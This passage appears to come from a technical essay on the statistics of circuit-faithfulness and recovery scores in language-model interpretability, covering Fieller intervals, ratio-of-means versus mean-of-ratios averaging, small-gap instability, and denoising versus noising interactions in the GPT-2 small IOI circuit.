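The delta-method interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the approximate standard error from the Taylor expansion. The percentile bootstrap resamples the prompts with replacement and recalculates the score, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits. The bootstrap limits below are approximate and assume normally distributed averages.

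| True gap | Fieller | Delta method | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.57 to 1.09 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.57 to 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 to 4.14 | −0.20 to 1.80 | −0.03 to 3.6 |
| 0.15 | every value | −0.87 to 2.47 | −5 to 8 |

With a gap of 1.0, the delta method, the bootstrap and Fieller's method all work. With a gap of 0.25, the delta method gives an upper limit less than half of Fieller's, because it forces the interval to be symmetric. The bootstrap captures the skew, so its limits are close to Fieller's as long as the resampled gap almost never changes sign. With a gap of 0.15, the delta method and the bootstrap still return finite limits, even though the data don't exclude any value.

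Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that no procedure can always give bounded intervals and also achieve its stated confidence level, because the true gap could be so close to zero that the true score is larger than any limit the procedure is likely to produce. Koschat also proved that Fieller's procedure is the only exact one within a large class of sensible procedures. Ratsimalahelo proposes corrections for bias and skew that generally performed well in simulations. They always give bounded intervals, so Koschat's result applies to them too, and they are an improvement only for moderately small gaps.

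Ratsimalahelo also argues that Fieller's interval can be too long because it doesn't account for the true gap being nonzero. This argument has some merit if other evidence shows that the gap is well above zero, because the theorem doesn't apply when the true gap has a known minimum size. But knowing only that the gap isn't exactly zero doesn't help, because it could still be arbitrarily small.

Franz compared the methods in simulations with 20 and 500 pairs of measurements. In every simulation, Fieller's interval contained the true ratio about 95% of the time. The delta method and a refined version of the bootstrap did so when the denominator was clearly different from zero, and Franz recommends them only if the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. In one published dataset where the denominator was barely significant, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method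 Franz applied gave one below 10.

A common shortcut divides the numerator's standard error by the estimated gap, as if the gap were known exactly. In Franz's simulations, this failed when the denominator was noisier relative to its size than the numerator, even if both were measured quite precisely. In the running example with a gap of 1.0, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.13.

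The bootstrap can still be useful if it resamples a different quantity. *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques* (Hwang, 1995) bootstraps the standardized difference between the numerator and r times the denominator, then solves Fieller's quadratic with the resulting cutoff instead of 1.96. This method can produce unbounded intervals, and Franz found that it performed as well as Fieller's if there were enough measurements. It is also more accurate for skewed data, which could matter for KL divergence, where a few prompts can dominate the average. The denominator of KL recovery is never negative, so an error in the gap can't change the score's sign, but it can still make the score very large.

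Franz warns that if scores with unbounded intervals are left out, the remaining intervals can contain the true ratio much less often than 95% of the time, because the unbounded ones always contain it and count towards the 95%. A study that drops tasks with unclear gaps should therefore report how many it dropped.

### The parallel with weak instruments

Econometricians have studied the same problem under the name "weak instruments". An instrument is something that shifts a cause of interest and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, a gene variant might slightly raise people's alcohol consumption and affect their blood pressure only through that increase. The Wald ratio estimates alcohol's effect on blood pressure by dividing the variant's effect on blood pressure by its effect on consumption. The instrument is weak if it hardly changes consumption, which makes the denominator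 small compared with its standard error.

*Wald Ratio standard error* (2025) compares several methods in simulations with 10,000 people in each of two samples. In one run, five methods gave almost the same estimate, 0.18, with standard errors between 0.155 and 0.176. In another run, Fieller's method stopped with an error because the denominator was not significantly different from zero and its confidence interval would have included every value.

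Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proposed a remedy in 1949. To test whether the effect could be some value β, a researcher subtracts β times the cause from the outcome and checks whether the instrument predicts what remains. If β is correct, the instrument should not predict it. The confidence interval contains every β that passes the test. With one instrument, this is the same idea as Fieller's, and it also gives unbounded intervals when the instrument is too weak. The test remains valid however weak the instrument is, because it doesn't divide by the instrument's effect on the cause.

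Econometricians often check an instrument's strength with an F statistic. For a single instrument, F is the denominator divided by its standard error, all squared. By a traditional rule of thumb, F should be at least 10, which puts the denominator at least 3.2 standard errors from zero, close to Franz's three standard errors. The gaps of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.15 in the running example have F statistics of 100, 6.25 and 2.25.

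Dividing by a small gap also magnifies bias, which more data can't fix. In the genetic comparison, if a variant has a small direct effect on blood pressure, dividing by its weak effect on consumption magnifies that direct effect. Similarly, if an ablation has a side effect that adds 0.1 logits to the circuit's result but not to either reference score, the normalized score rises by 0.1 when the gap is 1.0 logits and by 0.4 when the gap is 0.25 logits. Confidence intervals for sampling error don't account for this bias.

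The parallel with a Wald ratio is limited because a recovery score is defined by its gap. Changing the prompts or the ablation can therefore change the quantity being estimated, as well as its precision. A Wald ratio estimates a causal effect that exists apart from the instrument, so a researcher with a weak instrument can look for a stronger one.

### Noise floors in a study of circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimated the sampling error of the two-point score directly. They tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task, such as IOI sentences with two people, also works on another, such as IOI sentences with three. A circuit found on the other version nearly always scores somewhat differently from one found on the version being tested, so they needed to know how large a difference could be due to chance.

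For each version, they measured the faithfulness of a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections on two independent bootstrap samples from a test set of 200 prompts. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the version's noise floor at the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two scores. They counted a transfer from one version to another as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the larger of the two versions' noise floors.

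The median floor over 49 combinations of task version and model was 5.6 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, the floor is about 2.8 times the standard error of a single score, so the median floor corresponds to a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. Arithmetic had the lowest floors, at 1.3 to 3.1 points. The highest was 21.9 points, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on entity binding. In that task, the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model must name the object in a particular box.

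Another version of entity binding, which Rai and colleagues call "2-colour-box", had a floor of about 122 points on the same model. The empty circuit had almost the same logit difference as the full model, so the gap between them was close to zero. On these prompts, the circuit found on them had a faithfulness of 0.57, while a circuit found on ordinary two-box prompts scored 2.49, the highest of the 817 scores in the paper's transfer tables. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on the same version scored an unremarkable 0.83. The same prompts can therefore have a usable gap for one model but not for another.

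Rai and colleagues excluded the only comparison involving this version on Qwen, leaving 136 pairs. That was reasonable for scores on the colour-box prompts, but the rule of using the larger floor also discarded a comparison in the other direction. On the ordinary two-box prompts, the colour-box circuit scored 0.54, compared with 1.11 for the circuit found on those prompts. This 57-point loss is well above the largest floor of any version they kept. It might still be weak evidence about the mechanism, since a search on prompts with almost no gap has little signal and may have found a poor circuit.

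The floors measure only part of the uncertainty, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts without repeating the search for the circuit. But two circuits tested on the same prompts share the error in the gap and probably much of the error in the numerator. The floor is based on two independent samples, which don't share these errors, so it may overstate the noise in a comparison between similar circuits. The floor is also always finite, because it comes from bootstrapping the ratio itself. The 122-point figure, which Rai and colleagues call unstable, is better read as a warning that the gap is too small than as a measurement of the error.

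Strange scores can also come from the circuit itself. Of the 817 scores, 125 fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and the lowest, −0.85, came from an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that did worse than the empty circuit. A confidence interval for the gap helps to show whether a strange score comes from a small gap or from the circuit. If the gap is ten standard errors from zero, a score of −0.85 reflects the circuit's performance.

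Collecting more prompts is the simplest remedy when the true gap is small but not zero. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so raising a gap from 2.5 to 10 standard errors takes 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200 instead of 200. The original IOI study averaged the full model's logit difference over 100,000 sentences and got 3.56. Even if individual sentences varied with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of that denominator would be only 0.006. Sampling error in the denominator therefore can't explain the instability that Miller and colleagues later found in the circuit's 87%.

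## Averaging over prompts

The 87% for the IOI circuit is a ratio of means. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all their sentences, for the circuit and for the full model, and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. They could instead have calculated a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, which gives a mean of ratios. Collecting more prompts doesn't make the two results converge, because they estimate different quantities.

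Suppose three prompts have gaps of 4, 4 and 0.1 logits, and a circuit restores 3.2, 3.2 and 1 logits.

| Gap | Restored amount | Ratio | Weight in the mean of ratios | Weight in the ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.012 |

The mean of ratios is 11.6/3 = 3.87, and the ratio of means is 7.4/8.1 = 0.91. Without the last prompt, both would be 0.80.

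### Weights proportional to the gap

Write g(i) for the gap on prompt i, n(i) for the amount restored and r(i) = n(i)/g(i) for the prompt's own recovery score. Since n(i) equals r(i)·g(i), the ratio of means is

Σ n(i) / Σ g(i) = Σ w(i)·r(i), where w(i) = g(i) / Σ g(j).

The ratio of means is therefore a weighted mean of the per-prompt scores, with weights proportional to the gaps. (For the one-point score, the weights are proportional to the full model's logit differences instead.) The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, so it measures the expected fraction the circuit restores on a prompt picked at random, whereas the ratio of means measures the fraction it restores of the total gap across the dataset.

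An identity that Hartley and Ross published in 1954, restated in *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020), gives the exact difference:

ratio of means − mean of ratios = Cov(r, g) / mean gap.

In the example, dividing the covariance of −7.97 by the mean gap of 2.7 gives the difference of −2.95. When the mean gap is positive, dividing first gives the higher score if prompts with small gaps tend to have high ratios. The two averages agree if the ratio is unrelated to the gap, for example when the circuit restores the same fraction of every gap.

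Even a small constant side effect breaks this agreement. If the circuit restores 80% of each gap plus 0.1 logits, the ratios in the example become 0.825, 0.825 and 1.80. The mean of ratios is then 1.15, and the ratio of means is 0.84.

Physicists and chemists face the same choice when they measure isotope ratios by counting ions over repeated cycles. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011) shows that adding cycles reduces the bias of the ratio of means but not that of the mean of ratios. In that setting there is one true ratio and the counts vary by chance, so the mean of ratios is the worse estimator. This applies only partly to patching, because a language model has the same gap every time it processes the same prompt. The variation between prompts is therefore real, and the average per-prompt score is a legitimate quantity to measure.

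The mean of ratios can be impossible to estimate if the dataset contains gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Larger samples then contain smaller gaps and larger ratios, so the sample mean may never converge, as with Cauchy-distributed values. Franz takes the ratio of the sample means as the natural estimate, and Fieller's interval applies to that ratio, not to the mean of ratios.

### Gaps that change sign

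The gap is negative on some prompts, because the full model favours the right answer less than the corrupted run or the empty circuit does. If the last gap in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.1, its ratio would be −10 and the mean of ratios would fall from 3.87 to −2.80. The ratio of means would barely change, from 0.91 to 0.94.

Larger negative gaps also affect the ratio of means. Its weights still sum to 1, but some are negative, so it is no longer an ordinary average and can lie outside the range of the per-prompt scores. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 4 and −3, and a circuit restores half of the first gap and all of the second. The per-prompt scores are 0.5 and 1. The restored amounts, 2 and −3, sum to −1, and the gaps sum to 1, so the ratio of means is −1. If the gaps were 3 and −3, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

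The two averages also differ when a circuit's effect has the opposite sign to the model's gap. Suppose the gap is −1 on one prompt and a circuit moves the logit difference by +1. The circuit scores −1 on that prompt, which counts against it in the mean of ratios. In the ratio of means, the same +1 is added to the numerator and raises the score, provided that the total gap is positive.

### The IOI circuit sentence by sentence

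In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared both orders of calculation on the IOI circuit, keeping the original study's mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Dividing sentence by sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages than averaging first and then dividing. By the covariance identity, the circuit's percentages must have tended to be higher on sentences where GPT-2 small's own logit difference was lower.

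The scores in the tens of thousands of percent came from the few sentences where that logit difference was close to zero, but the middle half of the scores (the interquartile range) also spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were consistently higher when the sentence named the wrong person first ("John and Mary … John gave") than when it named the right person first.

Miller and colleagues found this concerning because they think a good description of a mechanism should have similar scores across the inputs it is meant to cover. If it doesn't, the circuit has at least partly been tuned so that very high and very low scores balance out. They conclude that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and ask researchers to report the worst case alongside the average.

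The garden-path score of 3.48 was also a mean of per-sentence ratios, so a few sentences with small gaps could have contributed to it.

### Circuits found for one prompt at a time

Wu and colleagues re-examined the spread in 2026 and reached a more reassuring conclusion. For this question, they tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject–verb agreement, IOI and year completion. They measured a circuit's quality by its unfaithfulness, |1 − recovery score|, so 0 is perfect and recovery scores below or above 1 both count as errors.

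The spread may arise because researchers usually find one circuit for a whole dataset, and that circuit fits some prompts better than others. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. They moved the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in 200 steps, added up how much each connection's changes moved the output measure, and kept the connections with the largest totals in absolute value.

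Unfaithfulness still varied widely between prompts. In one set of agreement prompts, a plural noun is followed by "from the" and a second plural noun, and the first noun is singular in the corrupted prompt. With a target of 826 connections (about 2.5% of those in GPT-2 small), most of these prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one (sample 78 in the paper) reached about 20.

Oddly, that prompt's unfaithfulness also rose from 0.267 in a circuit with only 31 connections to about 80 in a larger one. The output measure for this task is a difference in probabilities, so a circuit and the full model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 therefore requires a gap of at most 2/80, or 0.025, which means that making the noun singular hardly changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs on this prompt.

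The low value at 31 connections was probably a coincidence. Wu and colleagues liken the full model to a curve over many possible inputs, and a circuit to a second curve that approximates it. A poor approximation can still cross the true curve at one point, and a single prompt tests only one point. Adding connections can bring the curves closer overall while moving them apart at that point.

To reduce this noise, they define pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst unfaithfulness among the circuits found at a given size or any larger size. For sample 78, the pessimistic value at 31 connections is about 80 instead of 0.267. This measure can't rise as the circuit grows, so it doesn't reward a small circuit for a lucky match. However, one bad result at a large size can determine the value at every smaller size, and the value depends on which sizes the researcher tests. The measure also doesn't solve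 the problem of small gaps, because a prompt's gap is the same at every circuit size and still divides every error.

### Normalized and unnormalized error against the gap

Wu and colleagues then compared each prompt's error with the size of its gap, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Normalized error was negatively correlated with the gap, so prompts with small gaps tended to have the worst scores. Unnormalized error, the difference between the circuit and the full model, was positively correlated with the gap, so the same prompts tended to have the smallest unnormalized errors.

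The negative correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because dividing any error by the gap tends to produce one. The positive correlation is more informative. Together, they imply that the error grows with the gap but less than proportionally. For example, errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 on prompts with gaps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 give normalized errors of 2, 0.4 and 0.2. Ranking these prompts by normalized error would reverse their ranking by how far the circuit's output was from the model's.

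Wu and colleagues checked these trends across all the sentence templates in the three tasks, both models and every circuit size they tried. The trends mostly held, both with pessimistic unfaithfulness and, less clearly, with the ordinary kind. There were exceptions:

- Very small circuits sometimes showed the opposite relation between normalized error and the gap.
- Many correlations were not statistically significant, often because nearly every prompt in a template already had a low error.
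- One agreement template had only 11 prompts.
- In year completion, unnormalized error first rose with the gap and then fell. To allow for this, they left out the top 30% of each template's range of gaps.

Leaving out the largest gaps weakens the general claim that errors grow with the gap. It has less effect on the narrower claim that prompts with small gaps don't have unusually large errors, which is the claim that matters for explaining extreme scores. The trends also mostly held when Wu and colleagues averaged connection scores within each template before choosing a circuit, which is closer to usual practice. Year completion was again the main exception.

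### Selective contribution scaling

A small denominator explains why errors look large on some prompts, but not why the actual error fails to shrink along with the gap. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism, selective contribution scaling, in which the most important connections contribute much less when the gap is small, while the contributions of the many minor connections change little. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important connections and omits the minor ones, so it omits a larger share of the total contribution when the gap is small.

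In a toy model where every connection feeds directly into the output, suppose the main connections contribute 0.40 on one prompt and 0.04 on another, and the minor ones contribute −0.05 and −0.03. A circuit with only the main connections gives these results:

| Main connections | Minor connections | Gap | Unnormalized error | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
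| 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, yet its unfaithfulness there is 21 times as high. If every contribution were positive, the omitted part could not exceed the gap, so unfaithfulness could not exceed 1. Values such as 20 and 80 occur only when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, or when connections behave differently once the researcher has ablated the others.

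The evidence for the mechanism is three correlations. On prompts with smaller gaps, the scores were spread over more connections. When the scores were more spread out, the circuit contained a smaller share of the total score, and a smaller share went with higher unfaithfulness. Each step makes sense, but Wu and colleagues did not test any of them by intervention. The unnormalized errors directly support their conclusion about extreme scores, so it doesn't depend on this mechanism.

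### The case for the ratio of means

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for judging a circuit over a whole dataset, although they acknowledge that an average of per-prompt errors is easier to interpret. One of their reasons is that search methods usually add up each connection's scores over all prompts. Because gradients are linear, this amounts to searching for a circuit that explains the summed gap, so the ratio of means tests the circuit against the same target. They note that this argument is limited, because a researcher could instead divide each prompt's scores by its gap during the search, which would make the mean of ratios the matching test.

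Their stronger reason for using the ratio of means is that a score should not heavily penalize errors on prompts where the model's behaviour barely changes. Two prompts with the same unnormalized error contribute equally to the error in the ratio of means, but the prompt with the smaller gap counts more in an average of ratios.

But errors in opposite directions cancel in a ratio of means. In the example with gaps of 4, 4 and 0.1, the circuit falls short by 0.8 logits on each of two prompts and overshoots by 0.9 on the third. The overshoot cancels more than half of the total shortfall, which is why the score rises from 0.80 to 0.91 when the third prompt is included. The absolute errors add up to 2.5 logits, or 31% of the total gap, compared with the 9% that the ratio of means implies. A mean of signed ratios allows the same cancellation.

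*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids both problems by defining faithfulness as the average absolute or squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt, without dividing by a gap. Lower values are better, and opposite errors can't cancel. The result is in the units of the output measure rather than on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Is the spread benign?

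Wu and colleagues call the spread between prompts largely benign, while Miller and colleagues take it as a sign that a circuit fails on individual prompts. Percentages alone can't show which view is right, because a circuit can score terribly whether it is wrong by 0.03 logits on a tiny gap or by 3 logits on an ordinary one. Deciding between the two views requires measurements that don't divide by the gap.

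Wu and colleagues better explain the most extreme scores, because their unnormalized errors show that circuits are not unusually far from the model on prompts with tiny gaps.

Small denominators are less likely to explain the interquartile range, because it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of sentences, and few IOI sentences have a logit difference close to zero when the average is 3.56. At that average, a difference of 50 percentage points corresponds to 1.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of the right name by about six. Some of the range may still come from sentences with moderately small denominators.

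Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between prompts in the probability that the circuit for completing Python documentation gave to the right answer. This probability wasn't divided by anything, so small gaps can't have caused the variation. But the variation doesn't show that the circuit differs from the model, because the model's own probability may vary just as much. The difference between the two probabilities on each prompt would be more useful.

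In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a circuit clearly failed on a single prompt. They took the circuit for an agreement prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to another, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.120 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the borrowed circuit favoured the incorrect form by 0.224. The two circuits shared only about 13% of their combined connections. Wu and colleagues' reassurance therefore applies to circuits found for the prompt itself or for similar prompts. Miller and colleagues tested a single IOI circuit for 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders.

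Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested that circuit by a criterion that involves no division, namely whether it chose the same one of the two names as GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, the circuit had a two-point score of 0.956, calculated as a ratio of means. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Three circuits from automatic searches also agreed with the model on fewer than half of its errors, with rates from 11.4% to 41.7%.

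The model makes few errors on this task (225 in one set of 26,000 sentences), so they hardly affect an average. Under mean ablation, the gap on these sentences tends to be negative, because the empty circuit's logit difference is close to zero and the model's is negative. A circuit that gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one therefore increases the ratio of means, even though it fails to reproduce the model's behavior.

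The 15.2% agreement is far below the 50% that guessing would produce, so it can't be explained by the model's near-indecision on these sentences alone. Zhang and colleagues also compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided, and the difference in agreement remained in every IOI test. They then added attention heads to the circuit at 63 combinations of head and token position. On new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size achieved less. The original circuit was therefore missing computations that lead the model to its wrong answers.

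The result doesn't hold for every task. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But agreement was only 46.7% on correct answers where the model was as undecided as it was on its errors, so on this task the circuit's lower agreement on errors came from close decisions.

On balance, Wu and colleagues are right that an enormous per-prompt score is usually weak evidence about the circuit. Miller and colleagues' broader worry still applies to the IOI circuit, which fails on a particular kind of sentence. That failure is visible in the circuit's answers but barely affects its average score.

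### Limiting each prompt's influence

A researcher who wants to explain the model's answer to one particular question cannot average over prompts before dividing. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) searched for circuits that explain single answers and found that the recovery score jumped above 1 and below 0 as the circuits grew. They give three examples from multiple-choice marketing questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measure the output as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

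| Full model | Corrupted run | Circuit | Gap | Absolute error | Recovery score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.43 | 1.09 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The published scores in the last two columns come from unrounded values. In the middle row the gap is negative because the model did better on the corrupted question than on the original. The circuit favoured the correct answer less than the full model did, even though its score of 1.32 looks like an overshoot.

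The clipped score is their replacement, which they call Normalized Deviation Faithfulness:

clipped score = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |gap|, 1).

The clipped score equals 1 minus the unfaithfulness, with anything below 0 set to 0. Since every value lies between 0 and 1, no single question can dominate an average. In the example with gaps of 4, 4 and 0.1, the clipped scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and their mean is 0.53 instead of 3.87. Errors in opposite directions also can't cancel in the average.

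But the clipped score still divides by the gap, so a prompt with a tiny gap will nearly always score 0 unless the circuit is almost exactly right. In the table, an error of 0.14 and one of 1.09 both score 0. A low average can mean that the circuits are poor or that many prompts have small gaps. Wu and Barez report that circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on general-knowledge questions, but this average includes low scores from both causes.

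Their comparison on IOI mixes two kinds of average. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's connections, circuits for single prompts recovered on average less than 50% of performance on each prompt, whereas one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of overall performance. They attribute the difference to noise in the single-prompt searches, which is plausible, but some of it could arise because the first figure is an average of per-prompt scores and the second is a single score for the whole dataset.

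### Dropping prompts with small gaps

Some researchers keep the mean of ratios but remove prompts with small gaps. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) did this when testing how Qwen2.5-7B predicts the next symbol in a random sequence of zeros and ones. They patched activations between sequences with different counts and calculated a recovery score for each pair. They kept 229 of 256 pairs after removing those with small denominators, but do not state the cutoff.

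On the remaining pairs, patching the whole activation vector at layer 24 recovered 0.887 on average. Patching a small set of directions learned from other pairs recovered 0.880, and patching random directions recovered −0.047. The filter is unlikely to have created this contrast, because all the patches were scored on the same pairs. The sizes of the averages are less certain. If the 27 removed pairs had averaged 0, including them would lower the 0.887 average to 0.79, and if they had averaged −10, it would fall to −0.26. The ratio of means would be much less sensitive to these pairs. If their gaps were a twentieth the size of the others, and the others were all equal, an average of −10 would lower the ratio only to 0.82.

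Filtering prompts by their gap has a clear advantage over removing extreme scores, because a researcher can choose the prompts without knowing how the patch performed on them. The gap depends only on the clean and corrupted runs. Removing scores after seeing them could remove real failures.

The result can still depend heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 4 logits, and a circuit restores 80% of each gap plus a constant 0.1 logits.

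| Smallest gap kept | Prompts removed | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Without a cutoff, the mean of ratios has no finite value in this case. A strict filter brings it close to the ratio of means, but only by discarding a quarter of the prompts.

Filtering also changes which prompts the score describes. In the experiment with zeros and ones, a small gap means the model's prediction hardly differed between the two sequences, so the filtered average describes only pairs where it clearly differed. A filter on the absolute gap keeps prompts with large negative gaps, while one that requires a positive gap limits the result to prompts where the model behaves as expected.

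Many studies similarly keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) studied how four models detect errors in simple arithmetic, and kept a pair of solutions only if the model accepted the correct one and rejected the faulty one. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B did so for about 99% of the pairs, but the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-1.5B did so for only about 60%, so the resulting circuits describe different shares of the task.

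Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly makes small or negative denominators less common, but they can still occur because a model can be right by a narrow margin. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the mean of per-prompt ratios and enlarged each circuit until its average was between 99% and 101%. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. The filter also removes the prompts that the model gets wrong, where the IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small least often.

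In some experiments, dropping prompts with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs would remove the condition under study. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines token sequences that make a model switch language, and uses scrambled versions of them as a control. A scrambled trigger should have no effect, so the clean and corrupted runs have almost the same logit difference, and even small fluctuations after patching would become very large percentages of the gap. The study instead plots the control in logit-difference units, where the patched values stay within the narrow band between the two runs at every layer.

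## Why shares of the total effect need not add up to one

A recovery score can mislead even when the gap is large, the estimates are precise and every prompt gives the same result. Researchers tend to take a score of 0.50 to mean that one component accounts for half of the model's behaviour and the other components account for the rest. This reading is correct only if the components' effects add up to the total effect.

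Suppose that two components, A and B, carry the whole gap between the corrupted run and the clean run. A researcher patches each one alone and divides its effect by the gap. (For noising, the effect is the amount by which the output measure falls.)

| Arrangement | Denoising shares of A and B | Sum | Noising shares of A and B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 60%, 40% | 100% | 60%, 40% | 100% |
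| B works against A | 200%, −100% | 100% | 200%, −100% | 100% |
| Either one is enough | 100%, 100% | 200% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 0%, 0% | 0% | 100%, 100% | 200% |
| B only passes on A's result | 100%, 100% | 200% | 100%, 100% | 200% |

Shares of the total effect are parts of a whole only when components contribute separately. If component B works against component A, their shares still sum to 100%, but A's share could be 200% and B's −100%, and a component can't produce 200% of an effect in any ordinary sense. If B only passes on A's result, patching in either direction counts the same effect twice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a late component by denoising also restores the effects of the earlier components it has read from.

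### Pure effects and the interaction

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a treatment's effect through an intermediate variable from its effect by other routes. In patching, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the intermediate variable is the patched component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to work out what denoising and noising measure.

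Their derivation needs four runs. In the running example, suppose that the head which raises the logit difference from 0 to 1 under denoising is also the head which lowers it from 2 to 1.7 under noising:

| Run | Head's output | Everything that bypasses the head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 2 |
| Denoising | Clean | Corrupted | 1 |
| Noising | Corrupted | Clean | 1.7 |
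| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

The total effect, clean minus corrupted, is the gap of 2. It has three parts:

- pure indirect effect = denoising − corrupted = 1
- pure direct effect = noising − corrupted = 1.7
- interaction = clean − denoising − noising + corrupted = −0.7

The pure indirect effect is what the head contributes when the rest of the model is corrupted, and the pure direct effect is what the rest of the model contributes when the head is corrupted. The interaction is the total effect minus both. Here it is negative because the head and the rest of the model contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions.

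Denoising measures the pure indirect effect by definition, which here is 1. Noising measures the clean value minus the noising value, which is 0.3. This is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, 1 − 0.7. The head's share of the gap is therefore 50% by denoising and 15% by noising. The shares differ because only noising counts the interaction as part of the head's effect. The four numbers can't settle which share is right, because the interaction belongs jointly to the head and the rest of the model.

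An interaction of −0.7 is realistic for a head with backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. A head that adds 1 logit would then appear to add only 0.3 under noising.

The decomposition applies only to patching between two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the average activation, so mean ablation doesn't define a pure indirect effect or an interaction.

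### When the interaction vanishes

Write δ(M) for the change in the component's output between the corrupted run and the clean run, and δ(B) for the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ(M)ᵀ · H · δ(B),

where H contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over all mixtures of the two changes. Second derivatives measure curvature, in this case how far a move in one direction alters the effect of a move in the other. The interaction can't be larger than the length of δ(M) times the length of δ(B) times the greatest curvature in the region.

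The interaction is therefore zero if the component, or everything that bypasses it, is the same in both runs. It is also zero if the two effects add over the whole region, for example because the output measure is linear in the residual stream there. In either case, denoising and noising give the same share.

A nonlinear output measure can also create interactions between components. If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0, their interaction is zero in logits but −0.28 in probability.

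Choosing more similar prompts makes δ(M) and δ(B) smaller, which can remove most of the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping the two names in the IOI prompts, instead of substituting three unrelated ones, removed most of the interaction. Denoising and noising then ranked the heads almost identically. But noising no longer placed any of the circuit's four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, among the top 26. With unrelated names, one of them ranked second. The heads that detect repetition probably ranked lower because the swapped prompt also repeats a name. Agreement between the two directions of patching is therefore good evidence that a share is well defined for a given pair of prompts, but weak evidence that the experiment has found the whole mechanism.

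### Backup and opposing heads in the IOI circuit

When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the interactions are often larger than the effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged the following values, in units of logit difference, over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The ranks are among all 144 heads, and rank 1 is the most helpful.

| Head | Type | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
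|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
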